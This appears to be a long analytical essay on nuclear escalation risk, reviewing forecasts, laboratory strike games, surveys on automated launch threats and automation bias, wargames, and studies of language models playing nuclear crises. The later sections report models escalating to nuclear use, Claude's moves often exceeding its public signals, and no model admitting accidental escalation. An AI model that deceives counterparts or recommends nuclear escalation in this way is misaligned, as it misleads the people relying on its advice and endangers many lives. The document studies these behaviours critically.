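The yearly figures assume a constant risk over 20 years. At those rates, the chance of 77 years without such a catastrophe would be 96%, 82% and 67%, so we have little historical basis for choosing between the groups. Superforecasters have proved their skill mainly on questions that resolve within a few years. Experts may know more about nuclear weapons, but worrying about them is also part of their job. Respondents thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause.

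Forecasters can also estimate how particular events would change the risk. In Open Nuclear Network's *US-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, they judged that clashes in the South China Sea posed the highest near-term risk of conventional conflict but raised the nuclear risk relatively little. They put the chance of new US nuclear deployments at 8.6% if China gave up its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first or either country resumed nuclear testing. Such deployments would fall short of nuclear use, but governments could compare forecasts about such steps with what happens, without waiting for a nuclear war.

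### Separating escalation from de-escalation

The same figure for the risk of war can describe two very different situations. Kempkey and colleagues therefore express the chance that a smaller conflict draws the great powers into war with each other as the product of three probabilities: that great powers become involved on opposing sides, that this creates pressure to escalate, and that leaders fail to contain it. They study great-power war in general, not nuclear use, and give no numerical estimate of the risk.

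None of the dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War led to direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the pressure may have been high but leaders usually contained it. The two invented histories below show why this matters. In both, great powers have already become involved on opposing sides.

| | Low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious pressure to escalate | 2% | 50% |
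| Chance that leaders contain it | 50% | 98% |
| Chance of great-power war | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of war if containment becomes 10 points less likely | 1.2% | 6% |

Each history has about a 67% chance of producing 40 such conflicts without a great-power war. But the same loss of control barely changes the risk in the first history and makes it six times as high in the second. Kempkey and colleagues think Cold War leaders relied on well-tested communication channels, recognised red lines and hours in which to decide. AI could weaken or strengthen these protections.

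Their evidence for high pressure is suggestive but not conclusive. They cite the 1,152 false alarms, the weak safeguards at Malmstrom and a study of 58 cases in which great powers had promised to defend an ally, which found that the adversary escalated anyway in 41% of cases. But a false alarm that a technician dismisses in two minutes creates little pressure, and most failures of deterrence did not bring anyone close to nuclear war. To tell the two histories apart, researchers would need to know how far each alarm or crisis went before someone stopped it. Historians still disagree about whether Able Archer, the most closely studied case of 1983, created a real danger of nuclear war.

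## Experiments with people

Researchers can put hundreds of people into the same small conflict, change one detail and count how many attack. Historians cannot do this with a real crisis, for example by rerunning Able Archer with a different officer on duty. The experiments include games that students play for money, surveys of the public and members of parliament, and wargames.

### Attacking out of fear

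In the preemptive strike game, two strangers sit at separate computers, each with some money and a button. If neither presses the button, both keep everything. If one does, that player pays a small sum and the other loses a much larger one. If both press, only the faster press counts. Pressing never earns a player money, so the likely motives are spite and fear that the other player will press first.

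Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi published the first results in 2013. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) reports that about half of the players in that experiment pressed the button. When the other player had no button and so posed no threat, only one player in 26 did.

Each player in the original game started with 1,500 yen. A successful attacker lost 100 yen and the victim lost 1,000. Let p be the chance that the other player presses, and suppose both are equally fast. Waiting costs an average of 1,000p yen. Pressing costs 100 yen if the other player waits and an average of 550 yen if both press, so its average cost is 100 + 450p yen. Pressing therefore costs less than waiting when p is above 18%.

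Two later versions used smaller losses, which changes this strike threshold. Mifune and colleagues ran one with 399 Japanese students. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes the other, which had 176.

| Experiment | Attacker's loss | Victim's loss | Strike threshold | Share who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2013 | 100 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | about 50% |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 100 yen | 400 yen | 40% | about 40% |
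| 2017 version | 100 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |

In the original game, a player who correctly guessed that half of the others would press had good reason to press too. This is close to Schelling's story of the burglar and the householder, since the only danger to the players came from each other's fear. In the 2017 version, too few people pressed to make pressing worthwhile, so the players who attacked in self-defence had misjudged the danger. The threshold alone doesn't predict how many people attack. The game with the highest threshold had twice as many attacks as the 2017 version, but the samples and procedures differed in too many ways to say why.

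Spite is harder to dismiss as a motive in a Chinese version of the experiment. Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, analysed the choices of 140 students. When both players had a button, 57% pressed it. When the opponent had none, 32% still did. These players had no attack to fear, so some may have acted out of spite. But the instructions asked everyone to protect their money and described pressing as a way to stop the other player from causing a loss, which could have suggested a threat where none existed.

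Liu and colleagues then offered the students a second button, which cost each player 10 coins and ruled out any further attack. Among players who faced a threat, 46% chose this button and only 13% chose the harmful one. Most of them apparently wanted safety and did not want to hurt anyone. Governments rarely have such an option, because almost anything that disables a rival's missiles also leaves the rival exposed.

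The students also rated their emotions. Players who could be attacked reported more fear than the others, 4.9 against 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and more hope, 5.1 against 3.7. Fear was associated with more attacks and hope with fewer, although the evidence about hope was weaker. The students answered these questions after deciding, so some may have reported fear to justify their choice. The question about fear also asked how worried they were that the other player would press, which measures an expectation as much as an emotion.

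Crisis decisions usually involve a small group of advisers, so Mifune and colleagues also had teams of three play the game. Each team had five minutes to talk in a soundproof room. Teams facing other teams attacked about as often as individuals facing individuals, so discussion did not make them more peaceful. Teams facing a single person attacked about twice as often. The researchers had expected people to fear a group more than an individual. One of their explanations is that the teams expected a lone opponent to attack out of fear. If so, a government that feels strong could still attack out of fear itself, because it expects a weaker rival to panic.

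People who press the button nearly always do so within a second of the start. In Mifune and colleagues' experiment, they had five minutes to think beforehand and used the time to get ready. In a real crisis, people might likewise use extra minutes to prepare a faster launch.

### When players can see each other's weapons

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players build up earnings over many rounds of a first-strike game. Either player could "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim lost everything earned so far, earned much less from then on and could never strike back. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to separate spite from the fear that the other player might be spiteful. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, which led up to 80% of players to strike. Trust between the players greatly reduced hostility.

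In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added weapons. They paired 228 students at an Australian university for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned a few Australian dollars and could buy one "rocket" for A$1. Striking cost A$1.50. If the player with more rockets struck, the victim lost all previous earnings and 90% of future ones. If both had the same number, a strike ruined both. If the player with fewer rockets struck, only that player was ruined. Two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never buy a rocket or strike.

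| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 29 | 45% |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 29 | 10% |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, rockets visible | 30 | 70% |
| Same head start, with trade | 26 | 27% |

When rockets were visible and both players started with none, in 12 of the 29 pairs both players bought one every round, stayed level and never fought. In the other 17 pairs, one player fell behind at some point, which took only one missed purchase. The player in the lead struck in 13 of these pairs, nine times at the first opportunity.

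Hiding the rockets prevented most of the strikes. In 16 pairs, one player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and none of these pairs fought. In the three pairs where someone struck, the players had equal numbers of rockets and both lost nearly everything. One of the three strikers said afterwards that it had been a mistake. Secrecy didn't reduce spending on rockets, which averaged A$7.60 per player, compared with A$7.22 when the rockets were visible. Most buyers said they wanted insurance, and fewer than 5% said they bought rockets to strike.

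These results support the worry that AI surveillance could make hidden missiles dangerous to own by revealing them. Doubt about whether a strike would succeed restrained players who might otherwise have attacked. However, either both players could see the other's rockets or neither could, so the experiment leaves out the important case where only one can. If only A's sensors improve, only A will lose the doubt that restrains it, and B may guess that this has happened.

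The pairs with a built-in head start also help assess Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument that unequal rivals may have less reason to fight than equal ones. A lead of half a rocket was very dangerous, and 15 of the 21 strikes happened when the gap was that small. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, too wide for the weaker player to close in one round. A secure lead may therefore be safer than a narrow one. But the players chose how far ahead to get, and those who built a wide lead and then did not strike may have been more peaceful to begin with.

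Trade cut the strike rate from 70% to 27%. In each round, the two players could share A$7 if they agreed on how to split it, and a strike ended these deals for good. They nearly always agreed, usually on equal shares. It is doubtful that trade would protect nuclear rivals this well. Abbink and colleagues point out that the European powers traded heavily before the First World War, while the two sides in the Cold War traded little and never fought each other directly.

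### Preventive war in the laboratory

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) designed a game in which only the declining player could start a war, to separate preventive war from the fear of being attacked. They ran several versions with 470 Chinese students, who each played 20 rounds.

Each round had two stages. In each, the rising player proposed how to divide 10 tokens, and the declining player could accept or fight for all 20 tokens, at a cost of 5 tokens to each side. In the standard version, the declining player had an 80% chance of winning a war in the first stage but only 30% in the second. Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth 11 tokens on average (0.8 × 20 − 5). The rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage and had little reason to offer anything in the second, so war should be certain if players care only about their average winnings.

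| Version | Prediction | Share of rounds with an early war |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | War | 57% |
| Declining player's early chance of winning is 70% | Peace | 41% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | Peace | 44% |
| Players can chat before each round | War | 29% |
| Same two players in every round | War | 37% |
| War costs each side 9 tokens | Peace | 27% |
| War costs each side 1 token | War | 72% |

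The predictions were right about the direction of each change, but the outcomes were much less certain than predicted. Players avoided many wars that were predicted to be inevitable and fought many that made no financial sense. When the rising player in the standard version offered all 10 tokens, 47% of declining players still fought. They gave up a safe 10 tokens for an 80% chance of winning 15 and a 20% chance of losing 5. That gamble gains one extra token on average, and very cautious people would not take it.

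Binding promises helped less than the theory predicts, partly because rising players often offered too little. The rising player needed to offer at least 11 tokens in total to make peace as attractive as war, but offered less in 42% of rounds. Declining players fought after 60% of these low offers and after 32% of the better ones. A treaty that binds a rising power would face the same difficulty if its terms gave the weaker side too little.

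Players who could type messages to each other for two minutes went to war less often than players who could make a binding offer, even though nothing forced them to keep promises made in the chat. Many pairs used the chat to agree on an equal division, either 10 tokens in the first stage or 5 in each stage. Governments can talk too, but they have less reason to believe what they hear, and unlike the students in the experiment, they may have allies or voters to satisfy.

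The cost of war had the largest effect. When it was 9 tokens, early wars almost disappeared in the later rounds, after players had learned that peace was possible. This supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani's view that nuclear retaliation would deter a preventive attack on a state that was pulling ahead in AI. It doesn't answer the concern that a government might expect permanent domination if it waited, because a declining player who kept the peace risked, at worst, receiving no tokens for one round.

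### Threats that a computer would carry out

A government could try to make a suicidal nuclear threat believable by announcing that a computer will carry it out, because fear of retaliation would not stop a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether such a threat would frighten people in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there.

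Some people read that Putin would decide whether to launch. Others read that a Russian AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. Among 800 members of the public, those who read the automated version rated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat 12 percentage points higher on average. The automated version also raised the share who strongly opposed crossing Russia's line from 11% to 20%.

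Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the survey with about 1,060 people and removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to back down was too small to distinguish from chance. In a third survey, 117 members of parliament read both versions. They were about nine points less likely to support military action under the automated threat, but they estimated the probability of a Russian launch at about 39% in both cases.

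Oddly, the automated threat worked better on the MPs even though they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a computer was in control, the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates or thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The survey didn't test either explanation, and the result needs repeating because there were only 117 respondents.

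People in the first survey also thought an automated system was 13 points more likely to launch by mistake. The MPs saw no such difference. This could be because they expected a government to test the system thoroughly. It could also mean that politicians would underestimate the danger.

Even if automation makes a rival back down more often, it can greatly increase the risk of nuclear war. Suppose NATO would attack in 50% of such crises if Putin controlled the launch and in 41% if a computer did. Suppose also that Putin would carry out his threat in 39% of the cases where NATO attacked, as the MPs estimated. The risk of nuclear use is then about 20% with Putin in control and 41% with a computer that always carries out the threat. In this example, automation lowers the risk only if Putin would have launched after more than 82% of NATO attacks, even before counting launches by mistake.

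A real government would also struggle to prove that it had given up control, as Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge in a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). No state is likely to show a rival the source code of its launch system, and a state that benefits from automated threats has a reason to bluff. They argue that even partial belief might make a rival cautious, but they call the measured effects modest. The worst case is a real system that the rival takes for a bluff, because the rival would then cross the line as readily as before and the computer would launch.

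### Trusting a machine's advice

Officers already take advice from software, and experiments have tested how readily people follow it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. Each person then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. About half of the recommendations were wrong.

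People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to use the algorithm's advice, and people with a little experience relied on it too much. Among those with the most experience, the excess reliance levelled off. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

Only 25 of the survey's 9,000 respondents correctly answered the quiz questions about how AI works, so the upper end of the curve mostly reflects people who had used AI or heard a lot about it, rather than experts. An officer who uses a chatbot every day may therefore be near the point where people trust AI too much.

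In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers after 14% of recommendations and the comparison group after 23%. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, switching nearly twice as often when they read that it had undergone extensive testing as when they read that it was still in training. The comparison group switched almost equally often in both cases.

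Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that military education may protect against automation bias. But the cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds without advice, they were right 77% of the time, while the comparison group was right 52%, about what guessing would achieve. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept help, so the comparison group's more frequent switching is weak evidence of bias. The cadets also took part in 2025, three years after the others, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the others.

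Neither group followed the algorithm's advice significantly more often than the human analyst's. At least among these young people, the problem seems to be too much trust in advice from any source. If so, putting a human analyst between the software and the commander would be less reassuring, because the commander may accept the analyst's mistakes just as readily.

An operator in a warning centre might see correct output for years before the first dangerous mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a tool that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The advice in the aircraft task was wrong too often to reproduce this effect, so the results may underestimate how much an officer would trust a good warning system.

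People can also make deadly mistakes by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Training that only taught officers to doubt their software would make such mistakes more likely.

### Wargames with officials and experts

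Wargames let people argue in a team and respond to events, which makes them more realistic than surveys but harder to control. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) combined the two approaches by running the same game many times, with 580 players in all. Teams advised a government in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some had a cyber exploit, a secret way into the rival's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable.

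The games showed no immediate pressure on vulnerable teams to use nuclear weapons preemptively, even though those teams risked losing the ability to retaliate. The researchers worried more about teams with an exploit, because overconfidence in it encouraged aggressive counterforce campaigns. But vulnerability led teams to favour automating the launch of their weapons or giving local commanders advance authority to fire, and either could make an accidental launch more likely.

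This agrees with the arms-race experiment, where players struck when they could see that they were ahead and held back when they couldn't tell. It is also consistent with the preemptive strike game, even though people who felt vulnerable there often attacked, because doubt about a rival's intentions encourages attack while doubt about one's own success discourages it. Players in that game knew that pressing the button quickly would end the threat, so they were unsure only whether the other player would attack. A team with a faulty command system also has to ask whether its own strike would work and what the rival would do to it afterwards.

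AI surveillance could therefore make A less likely to strike, by easing its fear of attack, or more likely, by removing its doubt that a strike would work. Schneider and colleagues' result suggests that the false confidence of a government with a new weapon deserves at least as much attention as its rival's fear.

Uncrewed aircraft seem to make restraint easier. In wargames that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg published in 2022, players responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. Nobody had died, so they felt less need to retaliate. The same reasoning could make governments more willing to send drones into dangerous places and to shoot them down, so there might be more incidents even if each was less serious.

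In a 2020 RAND wargame, Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues had players direct American, Chinese and allied forces that included many autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. This is compatible with Lin-Greenberg's more reassuring result. After a drone is destroyed, leaders have time to decide that the loss doesn't matter, whereas a defence system that returns fire automatically may start the next exchange before they have discussed the first. But this was a single exploratory game, so it shows one way that escalation could happen and provides little evidence of how often it would.

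### From players to leaders

Experiments with ordinary people may be a better guide to what changes a leader's mind than to how often leaders would attack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 pairs of experiments, each run on both the public and an elite group, which found that the two generally respond to new information in the same way. Other studies have found large gaps between elites and the public in baseline support for using nuclear weapons. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how likely a president would be to press the button from the 57% of Chinese students who did, but the 24-point effect of a threat may have some counterpart in real crises.

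Small stakes are an obvious weakness of these experiments. Students earned about $10 on average in the preventive-war game and about $24 in the arms race. Nobody knows whether larger stakes would make people calmer. Multiplying every loss in the preemptive strike game by a million would not change the ratios between the losses, so the strike threshold would stay the same. A leader might become more careful with so much at risk, but would also have more to fear from waiting.

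The ratio of the attacker's loss to the victim's is less realistic than the size of the payments. In the original preemptive strike game, an attacker loses a tenth as much as the victim and never faces retaliation. That resembles a perfect disarming strike, which would be very hard to carry out against a large and varied arsenal. If attacking cost 900 yen instead of 100, the threshold would rise from 18% to 95%. The game is therefore a better guide to a crisis between two states with small, exposed arsenals than to one between the United States and Russia.

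Wargame players can give orders without facing voters, grieving families or a court, so they may be bolder than they would be in office. Officials may instead play more cautiously to look responsible in front of colleagues. Researchers can still compare teams that received different information, because no team faces real consequences, but they cannot assume that a real cabinet would be as willing to fire as the players were.

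The people who end up in a real nuclear crisis also differ from a random sample. Cautious leaders may settle a dispute early, so those still facing each other after two weeks are more likely to be stubborn, risk-seeking or trapped by earlier threats. By then they will be tired. The students finished the preemptive strike game in half an hour, whereas the officers aboard the submarine B-59 had spent weeks at sea in stifling heat.

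## Simulations with language models

Language models can replace human players in a wargame and write a reason for every move. Several countries are testing such models as aids to military decisions, so the advice they give matters.

Two studies from 2024 began this line of work. In one, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations that could trade, send messages, mount cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model tested escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones, but most models occasionally chose extreme violence or a nuclear strike.

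Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same US–China crisis, without nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when details of the scenario changed. Later studies used newer models and included nuclear weapons, but most did not compare the models with people.

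### Twenty-one simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games that lasted a total of 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely inspired by the early Cold War, one with better technology and more warheads, the other with a much larger army.

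On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and an actual move, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the next turn. The 30 possible moves ran from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but hid the scores from the models. The side that made the higher-scoring move gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

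Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a move scored at 125 or more, which meant at least announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a move one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident was told about it.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | "Tactical use" (450+) | Strategic threat (850+) | Full nuclear war (1,000) |
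|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of the 14 times each model played a side, and they count each move as it stood after any accident. All three full nuclear wars happened in games with a deadline. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning (950) and a series of tactical strikes (725), and the accident rule turned both into full nuclear war (1,000).

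Much of the publicity concerned a 95% figure. Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and that "tactical nuclear use" also occurred in 95%. King's College London repeated the second figure in its statement about the study, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. But the "tactical nuclear use" category covers every move scored at 450 or more, including two threats, scored at 850 and 950, in which no weapon is fired. Payne notes three cases in which a side made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were in three separate games and nobody fired a nuclear weapon later in any of them, nuclear use would have occurred in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%.

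That rate is still very high, but it is a share of games, not moves, so AI Frontiers was wrong to write that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". Payne counts 28 moves at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides' last moves in every game were also that high, the total would be 70 out of about 658 moves, or 11%.

Eight of the 30 moves were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. When the models de-escalated, they only fought less hard. The mildest move they made was to send all forces back to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of their choices.

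### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side holding more territory won. Six of these games ended well before the deadline with an outright win. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in the games with deadlines. The median of its highest move per game was 175 without a deadline, which meant deploying tactical nuclear weapons near the front, and 900 with one, midway between threatening the rival's cities and giving a final warning. It reached 450 or more in one of the six times it played a side without a deadline, and in all eight games with one.

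This change also affected who won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six out of eight with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and only two out of six with one, though its highest moves were about the same in both groups. GPT-5.2's average move rose from 78 to 200, much less than its peak did, so most of its moves were still far below the extremes.

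Chance alone is unlikely to explain this pattern. If GPT-5.2's nine crossings of the 450 line had been spread at random across the 14 sides it played, all eight deadline games would have included one only about 0.3% of the time. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios. In two of the four scenarios with deadlines, the state or its government faced destruction, while the open-ended scenarios concerned alliances and status. GPT-5.2 may have escalated because it was running out of time, because it had more to lose, or both.

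Either explanation would fit Ellsberg's formula, in which a state's strike threshold falls as it expects to lose more without nuclear war. In a winner-takes-all contest over minerals, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It then chose a limited nuclear strike and won. A human player who cared only about winning might have done the same.

### A scenario about striking first

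One of the deadline scenarios, First Strike Fear, comes close to the preemptive crisis that Schelling described. The prompt told both sides that the enemy was in the final stages of preparing a nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". In terms of the strike threshold, the loss from striking first was small, the loss from waiting was total, and an attack was nearly certain, so a leader who believed the prompt would strike at once.

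In one game against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose full nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another game between the two models, GPT-5.2 gave a final nuclear warning on the fifth turn, and an accident turned the warning into an attack. But when Claude played Gemini, Claude opened by sending its forces back to their starting positions. In its written reasoning, Claude noted that another part of its briefing rated the intelligence about the enemy as only moderately reliable, and that acting on bad intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent. Gemini de-escalated in response. Claude then built up pressure gradually and won.

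In its opening, Claude questioned the warning, much as Petrov did in 1983. One game isn't enough to establish that Claude would do this reliably, but it does show that the alarming prompt did not make every model attack.

Payne also mentions earlier rounds in which nobody enforced this scenario's deadline. GPT-5.2 de-escalated in those rounds, even though it was told in the prompt that survival required striking first. This suggests that the deadline itself had an effect, but Payne doesn't say how many such rounds there were.

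### How well the models read each other

Payne measured misperception by comparing each model's predictions with what its opponent did next.

| Model | Average error | Average bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

A positive bias means that opponents were more aggressive than predicted. GPT-5.2 tended to predict too much restraint and Gemini too little. The table may overstate how accurately all three models predicted non-nuclear moves, because every such move, from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, falls between 3 and 100 points. A model that predicted a protest when its opponent launched a border incursion was still within 50 points.

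The worst errors came just before the largest attacks. In one game, Gemini had watched GPT-5.2 signal stronger action than it took for many turns, and predicted all-out conventional war. GPT-5.2 chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into a full nuclear attack. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. But GPT-5.2's signal on that turn matched the move it chose, and Gemini couldn't see the signal in time, so the game's timing rule explains the surprise at least as well as deception.

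Claude's moves give better evidence of deception. Moves that scored below 200 matched its signals 84% of the time, but those between 200 and 500 went beyond its signals 70% of the time. Opponents could see this pattern in the record but did not adjust to it.

Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. The prompts asked each model to consider telling its opponent when it had escalated by accident, but none did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, which Payne compares to the human habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. With Claude, it was usually reasonable to infer that an escalation was deliberate. Out of 100 of its moves in the middle range, about 70 exceeded its signal, and accidents could have caused at most about 15 of those. Real accidents are much harder to believe when a rival often misleads deliberately,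 and this would be true of human leaders too.

### Whether the rules caused the escalation

The accident rule could only escalate moves. One step up turned a nuclear threat (350) into a nuclear strike (450), and three steps up turned a deployment of tactical weapons (175) into one. Accidents happened on about 14% of turns, far more often than would be expected in a real crisis. They inflate the counts in the table of crossings and make some differences between models look more meaningful than they are.

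Payne contrasts Claude, which never reached 1,000 (full nuclear war), with Gemini and GPT-5.2, which did. But GPT-5.2 never chose 1,000 and reached it only by accident, which could have happened to Claude too. Claude reached exactly 850 ten times, and an accident of two or three steps from there would have taken it to 1,000. If each of those moves had a 10% chance of an accident, and accidents of one, two and three steps were equally likely, Claude had only about a 50% chance of avoiding full nuclear war.

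Simulating only accidents that escalate is reasonable. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a stray aircraft and an unauthorised shootdown both made matters worse, while an accident that makes a state act more gently will rarely alarm anyone. Payne wanted to see how models handled unintended escalation, and it is useful to know that none of them admitted to it. But the study's main table should have separated chosen moves from accidental ones. One side out of 42 started a full nuclear war by choice alone.

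A second criticism concerns how the prompts described losing. Harvest of Mars, a history podcast, mocks the idea that a human leader given the winner-takes-all mineral scenario would back down and accept "technological obsolescence". The scoring also discouraged backing down, because territory decided who won, stronger moves gained territory, and civilian deaths counted for nothing. A concession could only bring a player closer to defeat, so the absence of concessions is weak evidence of what a model would advise if peace had some value of its own.

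Payne replies to a related objection, that Cold War details in the prompts had steered the models, by noting that the models behaved differently with the same briefings. This variation also weakens the criticism of the scoring. GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games even while losing, so the rewards did not dictate its choices. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. When Claude played itself in a different scenario, the game ended in seven turns, after nuclear moves of up to 850.

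The models' sensitivity to prompts could be dangerous in a real crisis. A frightened staff officer might well tell a model that defeat is hours away and that the enemy is about to strike. If that wording makes the model recommend nuclear use, the recommendation will reflect the officer's fear but look to the commander like independent analysis.

Payne's conclusion about deterrence, that nuclear threats rarely work, is weaker because the study does not report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 4 of the 28 nuclear moves at 450 or above, and after 27% of the 285 explicit threats. If they de-escalated 10% of the time without a threat, these results would suggest that threats helped, whereas a rate of 40% would suggest that they backfired.

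### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues used a much simpler task and a far larger sample. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about escalation in a crisis and 25 each about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and building nuclear weapons. The team varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that changed the framing, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models and collected about 380,000 answers.

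In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat, not use. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates of recommending both nuclear use (1.9%) and no escalation (58%).

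The advice depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ and some states do threaten early nuclear use.

Framing had less effect. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option increased nuclear answers by eight percentage points for DeepSeek and by four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It made no significant difference for the other five models. Payne found a much larger difference between his two groups of games. A model that has been losing territory for 15 turns may respond differently from one that has only read a description of a threat.

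A model's advice on escalation also poorly predicted its advice on arms control. Gemini and GLM declined to cooperate with arms agreements in about 70% of answers, although Gemini often recommended restraint in a crisis. The question format may exaggerate how often models decline. When the team added "none of the above" to a sample of the questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

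The most worrying result for anyone who wants to use these models as advisers is how often a model's answers to the same prompt varied. All five answers to an escalation prompt matched only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, and for 11% they included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all.

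All five answers agreed on only 43% of prompts, which may be less inconsistent than it sounds. If a model gave its usual answer 84% of the time on every prompt, all five answers would match on about 42% of them. But consistency varied between prompts. At least four of the five answers agreed on 67% of prompts, compared with about 82% for the hypothetical model, so the remaining prompts must have produced a wider mixture of answers. Those are probably the hard cases in which a government would most want advice.

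### What random advice would mean in a crisis

Suppose B's staff ask a model whether to threaten nuclear force, and its answer would be yes in 20% of runs. If they ask only once, chance determines whether they get a yes. They can't tell from a yes, however confident and well argued, that the answer would have been no in four out of five runs.

| How the staff use the model | Chance of advice to threaten |
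|---|---|
| Ask once | 20% |
| Ask five times and follow the majority | 6% |
| Ask five times and pass on the most forceful answer | 67% |
| Keep asking, up to ten times, until it says yes | 89% |

The randomness in a model's answers matters less than how people handle it. A staff that asks several times and reports the spread of answers gets a useful indication of how uncertain the result is. An officer who already favours a threat can keep asking until the model recommends one, then present only that answer. Taking the majority answer from several runs reduces chance variation but does not remove a consistent tendency. If 60% of runs produce a yes, the majority of five runs will be yes about 68% of the time.

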